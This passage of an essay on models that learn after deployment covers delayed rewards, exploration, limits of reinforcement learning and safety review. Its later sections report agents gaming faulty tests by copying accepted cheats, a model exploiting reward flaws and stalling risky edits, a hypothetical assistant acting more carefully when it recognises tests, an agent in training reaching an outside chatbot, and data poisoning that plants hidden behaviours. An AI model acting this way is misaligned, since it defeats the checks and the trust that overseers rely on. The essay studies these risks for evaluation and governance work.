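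$$p_{\text{early}} = p_{\text{final}} \times F$$

F is the share of eventual buyers who buy within the early period. If 2% of people buy within a day and F is 40%, then 5% will eventually buy. The first day's data would look the same if only 2% of people ever bought the product and all of them did so on the first day, so the system also has to learn from the timing of later purchases.

That timing can mislead when traffic changes. Suppose half of all buyers purchase on the day they click and half purchase a week later. If the number of clicks has doubled since last week, two thirds of today's purchases will be same-day ones, even though only half of buyers purchase that quickly. TWICE corrects for this by tracking how many purchases it predicted from each earlier group of clicks. It updates every hour, and late purchases change only the part of the model that predicts delays. In a live A/B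 test, revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions, including purchases, rose by 2.1%.

Kuaishou can estimate the delays because its advertising system handles billions of requests a day. A law firm has far fewer cases, and they vary much more.

### Early signals and value estimates

A developer could instead train on an early sign of the final result, such as whether the customer agrees to a second meeting. In *DMRL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested early signals on a short-video advertising platform. A language model edits the written instructions for an agent that adjusts advertising settings. A live A/B test measures each edit's effect for one day, and a predictor trained on past experiments estimates the seven-day result. Waiting one day instead of seven would raise the number of successive updates from 52 a year to 365.

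First-day results often reversed over a week. With one editing method, expected advertising spend was up 0.76% after a day but down 0.91% over seven days. With another, it was down 0.52% after a day but up 0.55% over seven. Both methods used the same predictor as DMRL, so having a predictor didn't prevent reversals. About 40% of users belonged to groups with high short-term value and low long-term value, or the opposite.

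DMRL raised the platform's measure of long-term value by 0.052% in the main test, and by 0.021% to 0.064% in tests at other times. Zhang and colleagues consider anything above 0.01% worthwhile, but they give no margins of error for these very small gains.

A learned estimate of the final result, like the value function Physical Intelligence used for its robots, can also give credit for intermediate progress. Suppose the estimated chance of a sale rises from 20% to 35% after a meeting, falls to 30% after a careless email, and becomes 100% when the customer signs. The credits are +15, −5 and +70 points, which add up to 80, the difference between the first estimate and the actual result. An agent therefore can't increase its total by arranging pointless meetings, as it could if each meeting earned a fixed bonus.

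This protection depends on the final result. If the developer trains on the estimates before the customer decides, the model may learn to do whatever raises the estimate. The value function also needs completed sales to learn from, so it is least reliable for a new product or an unfamiliar strategy.

### Trading compute for real time

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a system that uses simulated practice to reduce its need for real experience. It learned each of 26 Atari games from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. As it played, it learned a model of the game that predicts the result of each action.

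Before each move, EfficientZero ran 50 simulations in this model. Each simulation added only one new position to a tree of possible futures, although Patel describes them as dozens of simulated games. Over two hours of play, they added up to five million simulated positions. EfficientZero also replanned from recorded positions with its improved networks. On average, training used each recorded step about 300 times. Training on one game took four GPUs seven hours.

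After two hours of play, EfficientZero's average score across 26 games was 194% of the score of humans who had practised for the same time, on a scale where random play scores zero. Its median was 109%, and it beat the humans in 14 games. DQN, an earlier system, needed about 925 hours of play to reach similar scores. EfficientZero's results varied widely between games, however. It scored 414 points in Breakout against the humans' 31, but 97 in Private Eye against their 69,571.

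Scores depended heavily on the accuracy of the learned model. Without the part of training that keeps predicted states close to the real ones, the average score fell to 88% and the median to 34%. Outdated data also made the value estimates worse. In one game, their average error was 0.66 for the oldest data and 0.44 for the newest. Using fewer recorded steps from old games and replanning the rest with the current model cut these errors to 0.57 and 0.40.

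Atari games are unusually well suited to this method because their rules never change. Two hours of play is also enough to see the consequences of thousands of actions, whereas the first two hours of a year-long sale don't show how it will end.

### Practice environments that models build themselves

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel proposes something similar for language models and calls it dreaming. A model would write practice environments based on what it has seen at a user's workplace, rehearse in them and update its weights. A "/dream" command would use a huge amount of compute for this practice instead of compacting a long session. He thinks dreaming would be a fourth way to scale AI if it worked, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference.

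The robot experiment in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this. AI agents looked through recorded robot data and built related practice tasks in a physics simulator. Other agents attempted the tasks, diagnosed failures and revised a shared library of skills. In one case, a skill meant to lift an object by 6 cm lifted it only about 5 cm but still reported 6 cm. The agents tested each revision on all 22 practice tasks, because a repair for one task could break another.

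Success on new starting positions rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the fifteenth. The system then succeeded in all 30 trials on a real robot, while GPT-6 Astra Pro, using an earlier control method, succeeded in 14. However, the agents improved code and written instructions, not weights. The simulator already contained the laws of physics, and people checked that the success tests measured the right thing, whereas nobody has an equally reliable simulator of a company's customers. *DREAM* (2026) does change the weights. It rebuilds a robot's workspace in simulation and trains the robot on demonstrations generated there.

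For software agents, a language model can act as the simulator. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained one on recorded sessions to predict what an agent would see after each action and whether it had succeeded. These are the success rates of an 8-billion-weight Llama model after training with GRPO:

| Training experience | Online shopping | Household tasks | Realistic websites |
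|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulation only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulation, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Practising in simulation first let the agent do better with a sixteenth as many real steps. The benefit depended on the algorithm, since with PPO, mixing simulated and real experience did no better than real experience alone on the shopping task. The agents also remained poor at using realistic websites.

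Agents sometimes learn better in a simulator than in the real environment. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, agents trained in simulation beat those trained in the real environment, perhaps because the simulator responded more consistently. The method comes from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), which uses a language model to imitate the software's responses.

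*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate simulator. One model chooses an action, writes the reply it expects from the environment, and continues from that reply. This raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average score on three sets of agent tests from 28.5 to 32.9, though a 4-billion-weight model gained only 0.6 points. Training rewards both roles when the task succeeds, which gives the model an incentive to write replies that make success easy. The gains on outside tests suggest this didn't ruin the training.

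None of these experiments involved results that take months to arrive. Rehearsal could reduce the number of real sales conversations a model needs, but the result of each one would still take as long to arrive. If simulated customers liked a new pitch and real ones didn't, a developer who measures outcomes after 30 days would still wait a month to find out.

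## Limits on trial and error with real users and environments

A system may find a new sales pitch by practicing in a simulator, but someone eventually has to try it on a real customer, and it may work worse than the old one. Researchers use the term exploration for taking an action that may be worse than the current best in order to learn about it. A system that never explores can get stuck with an inferior method permanently.

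### What happens without exploration

Suppose a customer service agent can handle a late delivery in two ways. Sending a voucher satisfies 60% of customers, which the developer knows from long use. Phoning the courier would satisfy 70%, but nobody knows that yet. The agent phones the courier for ten customers and will continue only if at least six are satisfied. About 15% of the time, bad luck leaves five or fewer satisfied, and the agent goes back to vouchers. It then collects no more data on phoning, so it never discovers the mistake. Over the next 100,000 late deliveries, about 10,000 more customers will be dissatisfied than if the agent had kept phoning.

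The agent could instead keep phoning the courier in 1% of cases. After 1,000 such cases, about 700 customers would be satisfied instead of 600, too large a difference to be due to chance. If phoning really satisfied only 50%, the test would leave about 100 extra customers dissatisfied. Risking 100 dissatisfied customers to gain 10,000 satisfied ones is worthwhile for the company, but the customers in the test take the risk and later customers get most of the benefit.

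If phoning were equally likely to satisfy 50% or 70% of customers, those in the test would on average do as well as everyone else. Most new ideas have worse odds. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that new items on large platforms prove to be winners far less than half the time, so a system that assumes even odds shows them too often. These platforms also update only every few hours, so a weak item keeps reaching users until the next update.

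Language models explore a little by default because they sample each token partly at random, so they can answer the same request differently. But they mostly produce answers that already had a high probability.

### Google's and Pinterest's experiments

Ordinary A/B tests often make exploration look useless or harmful, because showing people unproven videos tends to lower viewing at first, and any video that becomes popular through exploration is then shown to the comparison group too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a Google short-video platform that kept these videos from reaching the comparison group by dividing the videos as well as the users. Users in each arm could see only that arm's videos, and each arm's share of the videos matched its share of the users.

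One arm ran the normal recommender, and the other reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places after a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only the reactions that came afterwards.

| Positive reactions after the help ended | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos that got there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
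| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. To test whether users benefit from a wider choice, the researchers hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the share hidden, and the drop grew over time. This is only indirect evidence that exploration helps users, because losing videos may hurt them more than gaining videos helps.

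In a more direct six-week test, the recommender added random variation to each video's score, with more variation for videos whose scores were less certain. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1–3%, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

Another test produced the result most relevant to training. It compared a model trained on data from a system that explored with one trained on data from a system that didn't. Neither model explored while serving users. Users were more satisfied with the first model, and its lead was still growing after three months, evidently because exploration had produced better training data.

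Later work made exploration more efficient. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) stopped YouTube from showing a new video to people who seemed much less likely to enjoy it than its average viewer. This cut exploratory views by 20%, yet the number of videos the system could recommend grew by 10%.

Pinterest has since measured the long-term effect of new content. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared users who saw only older content with users who also saw new content, keeping the total amount of content equal. New content made users more likely to return, which outweighed the short-term loss from showing them unproven items. In 2025, new content raised the number of shopping sessions by 18.5%, about five times its effect on other sessions in North America. But a recommender that never deliberately explored would still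 have shown some new content, so exploration can't account for the whole gain.

These results show that exploration can be worthwhile when a bad choice wastes a few seconds, but an agent's bad idea may waste a customer's day. The platforms also already had the new videos, whereas an agent has to come up with new approaches itself.

### Requests that happen only once

An agent normally handles each request once, whereas a platform can show one video to thousands of people. Having only one attempt rules out GRPO, which compares several attempts from the same starting point. Raymond Feng points out in the 2026 talk *Learning on the job: the future of post-training* that replaying a recorded support conversation can't show how the customer would have reacted to a different reply.

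Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a domain must therefore be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel. His example is computer use. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item is easy, but a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why computer use improved more slowly than coding, though he also mentions a shortage of visual training data and how much context video takes up.

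AI agents have become much better at using computers since February 2026, when Amodei put scores on OSWorld at 65–70%. In August, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld* (Zhao, 2026) reported 90.2% for a Chinese company's agent, and by September Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026). Some of the remaining failures may be due to faults in the benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failures from five benchmarks and found that 10.7% were successes that the automatic check had rejected and 4.7% came from broken tasks.

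Longer tasks are harder. In July, Steelman Labs (2026) reported in *Computer use is far from solved* that the best model scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and argued that older benchmarks were too static and tidy to represent real work. A month later, Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.57% and an agent called Sai scored 73%. These scores may not be comparable with the 20.6%, which counts only fully completed tasks. Furze (2026) found in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that, in everyday use, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had mostly solved the problem of operating a computer.

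Patel's description of progress as slow is therefore out of date, but his explanation may still be right. He expected rapid progress once AI models could themselves build accurate copies of websites. The scores don't show whether practice on copies caused the gains, because better vision or broader training could also have caused them. Court cases, elections and trading are harder cases for his claim, because nobody can build a copy that responds as the real world would.

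### Learning without a second attempt

One response is to replace GRPO's group average with the prediction of a value function, like the one Physical Intelligence used for its robots. Suppose the value function predicts a 90% chance of success on an easy request and a 20% chance on a hard one. Success then scores +0.1 on the easy request and +0.8 on the hard one, so the model learns more from the surprising result. A simpler method subtracts the average reward across all recent requests. If that average is 0.55, both successes score +0.45, which is too much for the easy one.

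Fallah and colleagues compared REINFORCE++, which has no value function, with PPO, which has one, in their test of resistance to manipulative users. REINFORCE++ reached a final success rate of 43.9%, within the margin of error of PPO's. Both did far better than the untrained model, so a model can learn from single attempts, though self-distillation did better than either.

Asking the user to choose between two answers restores a small part of the missing comparison and limits the harm from exploration. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of being good, at least one is good 84% of the time. But the user has to read both, and can compare them only on what they can judge right away. The method also works poorly for actions such as emailing a customer, because the agent can't send two different emails and ask which one the customer prefers.

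Where the task is mostly software, the developer can copy the files and programs and let the model retry the task in the copy, but the copy has to be accurate. Feng describes a training run in which network faults made about 10% of tool calls fail, and the model's responses kept getting shorter although nothing in the reward penalised length. If a single failure ruined the task, five calls would all succeed 59% of the time, but 20 calls only 12%. The model had learned to avoid a fault in the practice environment. Training inside the customer's own software avoids this mismatch, but the developer can no longer reset the environment.

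An agent can also explore through drafts. It might propose an unusual reply for an employee to approve, or change a separate copy of the code that the user can discard. A rejected draft takes some of the employee's time but does no other damage. But the developer learns only what the employee thought of the reply, not what the customer would have done after receiving it.

### The tasks users never bring

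Deployment traces contain few of the tasks that users expect a model to fail at. Steelman Labs wrote in July that people found it easier to do many computer tasks themselves than to give them to an unreliable agent.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and users give it 99 short tasks for every long one. Its overall success rate is 94.35%. If an update cut its success on long tasks to 10%, the overall rate would fall only to 94.15%. An update that made the agent good at long tasks would be almost as hard to notice, and users who had given up on long tasks might not try them again.

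Recommenders have the same problem. Gudmundsson and colleagues explain that a system that underrates new content shows it less and so collects even less data about it. They found that giving the existing examples more weight in training wasn't enough, and that the system had to show people more new content. The equivalent for an agent is getting people to give it tasks they normally wouldn't. A developer could pay testers, use its own employees, or offer customers a free attempt at work they would otherwise do themselves.

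### Can trial and error find new strategies?

Exploration helps only if the model sometimes produces the better strategy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already do. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p:

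$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance on each attempt is 0.01%, it has a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

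The evidence for this overtaking is weaker than it first looked. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) retested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. With longer answers and new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original, but two with 7 billion did not.

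The real losses came from the 2–3% of problems where training had made the model settle on one wrong answer. In one example, the original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. A deployed model that got stuck like this would stop producing the successes it needs to correct itself.

Even if training rarely removes abilities, it may not add many. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing answers within the length limit or getting them right more reliably. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases.

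*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents are different because they can build on what they find at each step. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, the trained agent solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. This result is suggestive, but if training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

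*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. A model may be able to do every step of a task but almost never put the steps together. In experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning failed when the model never produced a complete solution, and worked well after the model had seen a modest number of complete examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had only practised the separate skills did not improve.

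In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) helped models solve more problems. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it hadn't solved in 256 attempts. A teacher supplied worked solutions to these 20, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after reinforcement learning alone.

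Having millions of users therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will find new strategies. If a model uses a good strategy once in a million attempts, a million sessions will contain about one example, and its success will probably look like luck. Users can help more by showing the model what to do. A programmer who rewrites an agent's code may supply a solution that the agent would almost never have produced, much as Cai and colleagues' teacher did. These studies used models with no more than 32 billion weights, mostly on maths, so they don't show what the limit is for frontier models.

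### Irreversible actions and consent

The calculation about vouchers and couriers assumed that the company could recover from a bad result. Suppose an agent finds a faster way to clean up databases, but it destroys a customer's records once in 1,000 uses. After ten trials, there is a 99% chance that no records have been destroyed, so the new method will probably look better. Over 1,000 trials, there is a 63% chance that at least one customer loses their records. More trials would measure the risk more precisely, but would also expose more customers to it.

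Developers therefore have good reason to confine exploration to copies, drafts and reversible actions. The agent also has to recognise which actions are reversible. Deleting a file may be harmless if a backup exists, but an email with the wrong price may commit the company to a sale. Heavy penalties for mistakes don't fully solve the problem, because an agent can learn to avoid the work, as Composer did when it asked questions to put off risky edits.

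Consent is a separate problem. Someone who lets a developer train on their past conversations hasn't necessarily agreed to receive experimental answers in future ones. When a business deploys an agent, the business may approve an experiment, but its customers are the ones affected. Someone who receives an email from the agent may have no relationship with the business or the developer.

Software companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user. This is much easier to defend when the worst outcome is a dull video than when the test affects medical advice or a tax return. Doctors who test a treatment normally need the patient's consent and must be genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. A similar rule for agents would allow a developer to test two promising approaches on volunteers, but not to give someone an answer it expects to be worse just to learn from the result.

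Asking for consent also affects what the developer can learn. People who volunteer for experimental versions are probably more patient and more skilled with AI than other users, and may notice mistakes that others would miss. An approach that works well for them could fail with everyone else.

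## Testing and releasing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before releasing it, and the results are useful because people then use that same model. If the model keeps learning after release, the results describe an earlier version. Developers can test each new version, but thorough tests take time, which may limit how fast the model can learn from deployment.

### Why safety tests assume a fixed model

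*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains how this learning affects outside testers. If a government institute tests whether a fixed model could help someone make a biological weapon, its report stays valid until the next version is released.

The essay then describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. It might learn about hacking from security researchers who have good reasons to ask. It might learn to refuse less often, because most users who object to a refusal are legitimate and are happier when the assistant gives in. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more carefully there than elsewhere. All of this could happen without an attacker. Constant testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant could also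 learn from the tests.

These scenarios are hypothetical, but OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that training on users' approval can change a model in ways the developer's tests miss. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that safety training currently benefits from coming last. If a model keeps learning after release, what it learns later could weaken that training.

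In January 2026, AIGI thought that continual learning at scale was still far off for frontier models. Cursor was already training Tab on live use, though not quite in the way the essay describes. Each Tab checkpoint stays fixed while people use it, but they use it for only a few hours.

### Checkpoints, memories and private weights

What an evaluator can test depends on where the system stores its lessons.

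| Where the lessons go | What an evaluator can test | What is hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent central checkpoints | Each checkpoint, if the tests finish before release | Slow changes, and anything that takes longer than the release cycle |
| Private memories | The shared model with sample memories, and the rules for saving and deleting entries | The model's behaviour with each user's actual memory |
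| Private weights | The shared model, the training method and a sample of adapters | Most users' adapters, which nobody can read as text |

AIGI sets memory aside as an easier case, because a developer can remove a harmful lesson more reliably from a memory than from the weights. But *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, counts memory as continual learning, because the same question can get a different answer once the memory has changed. A model that passes its tests with an empty memory may therefore still behave badly with a full one.

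Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every user-specific change. A short automatic test might be affordable. If a million users each had a model that was updated once a day, and each test took ten minutes, testing would require about 7,000 machines running around the clock. But no company could have experts spend a week testing each of a million models.

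One proposal is to test the learning process itself. Evaluators would put many copies of a system through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At intervals, they would pause the learning and test each copy. They could also use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a real user's copy will change and warns the developer early.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the proposal. Tiny differences in experience could grow until prediction fails, as they do in weather forecasting. Every simulated history could also end well while one that wasn't simulated ends badly. If one user in 1,000 had a history that led to harmful behaviour, a test of 300 histories would miss the problem 74% of the time, and a million users would include about 1,000 such cases. The simulations also have to be long enough to catch late failures like those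 in Kongsilp's simulated shop.

### How review limits the speed of learning

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model, and OpenAI may stop training or drop a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The tests before staff use include replaying records of work with Codex to see how the new model tends to behave.

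These reviews do stop releases. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Training on whether users got their work done could easily reward the same persistence.

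Suppose a developer needs five hours to collect data, train and run automatic tests, as Cursor does for Composer, and then waits for a longer review before each release:

| Additional review | Releases a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1,752 |
| 1 day | 302 |
| 10 days | 36 |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 90 days | 4 |

In November, Amodei announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on later models, as quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). The wait does not apply to releasing the model to users. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before a developer may use a checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing.

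Neither rule would delay every Composer update. The ten-day wait would apply only to model families that had become substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, because many small improvements would together eventually trigger a review.

A developer could also keep training during a review, but the training data would come from users of the old version. After 14 days, the model in training would be 67 updates ahead of the released one. That is about the largest gap at which GRPO kept its accuracy in one of the earlier experiments, which used a small model.

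Running quick automatic tests on every update and a full review whenever the accumulated change is large is probably more practical, though someone then has to define "large". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run that learns from users may have no planned end, so a developer would have to decide how often to produce new documentation.

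### What each safeguard would miss

Automatic regression tests check whether a new version has become worse at something, but they can miss a slow decline. Suppose a developer accepts any checkpoint that scores no more than half a point below its predecessor, because scores vary that much by chance. If 20 checkpoints in a row each lose 0.4 points, the model gets eight points worse in about four days without failing a test. Comparing every checkpoint with the same older version would expose the decline. Keeta requires a new version of its agent to score at least as high as the current one, which also helps, though a worse version can still pass by luck.

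Fixed tests can also miss rare failures, and they cover only the harms someone thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines them with monitoring, simulated deployment and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each.

Staged release can reveal problems that testers didn't foresee, because a small group of real users gets the new version first. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But a small first group may not include anyone affected by a rare problem. A stage that lasts a few hours also can't reveal code that breaks a month later, or harmful behavior that users enjoy and don't report.

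Rollback limits the damage once someone has noticed a problem. But some of the bad version's actions can't be undone, and rollback doesn't remove what that version wrote into users' stored memories or into the records that the next version will train on. Rollback also takes more storage when each user has private weights, since the developer needs old copies for every user. Thirty daily copies of the 7.8-gigabyte adapter described earlier would take up 234 gigabytes per user.

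People may also react slowly. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, half the length of Composer's cycle.

AIGI suggests limiting drift by requiring a model that moves too far from the tested version to go through the tests again. But it is hard to measure distance in a way that reflects harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a model that used to refuse 99% of these requests now answers 99% of them. The average KL divergence between the old and new versions is only about 0.00045. If the model instead starts opening 60% of all its answers with a greeting, up from 50%, the divergence is about 0.02, which is about 45 times larger even though the change is harmless.

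A developer could measure drift separately on dangerous requests, but would have to know which requests to include. AIGI hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, but says mature methods for this don't yet exist.

### How experience can carry bad lessons

A developer also has to check the experience a model learns from. Agents that work in teams leave records of what they did and whether it succeeded, and a developer could easily add these records to a shared memory or a training set. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what agents learn from records that contain cheating.

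Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, along with instructions not to write code to fit the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

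Agents working in teams could read code their teammates had submitted and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. After seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents could start cheating without a teammate doing so first. Among agents working alone, 44% cheated when they read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 6% of those who had neither that sentence nor earlier work to copy.

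Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that later saw these cheats in the record also cheated. One reason may be that the record showed them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

It is less clear whether the habit lasts. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the habit carried over through the notes.

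All of the models had fixed weights, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting harm if it entered a shared memory or training set. It plausibly could, because a developer that selects successful sessions for training would also select the accepted cheats, and Composer has already learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

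Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could teach a model a hidden bad behaviour once the training data also included certain harmless examples. A developer that checks each batch of data separately could therefore miss the problem. The experiments mostly used two small open models and data constructed by the researchers, so they don't show how often this would happen with real sessions. Still, the result is a good reason to test the trained model as well as screen its data.

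### Rules for systems that learn after release

The EU's AI Act has two provisions written for learning systems that it classes as "high-risk". The high-risk category includes software for hiring and for judging who can get credit.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, hiring software that wrongly rejects graduates of one college gets no data on how well they would have done the job.

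Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. A provider could, for example, plan to retrain a credit model every month within stated limits on its accuracy and error rates.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

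A general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because it learns, but developers of the most capable ones have separate duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet those duties and comply with California's law on frontier models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and will revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities. Composer could go through 876 cycles in six months, so for a model like that, the duty to revise a report after a change matters much more than the six-month review.

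Outside evaluators would also need ongoing access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them the kind of access employees have, with continuous assessment and public reports at least every quarter. They could then examine how a developer chooses data and approves updates, instead of testing one checkpoint that users may have for only a few hours.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets makers of medical devices plan changes in advance. Congress authorised these predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can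 include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but the device must keep its intended use.

Suppose a manufacturer makes software that looks for strokes in brain scans. It could plan to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the current one in a separate set of scans. Extending the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan.

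Companies like Keeta could write similarly specific plans for customer service agents, because they know the tasks and can check the results. Cursor could specify how it trains and tests each version of Composer, but it couldn't specify everything Composer will learn from programmers. With private weights, a regulator could approve the learning method and its limits, but nobody would have tested most of the models people used.
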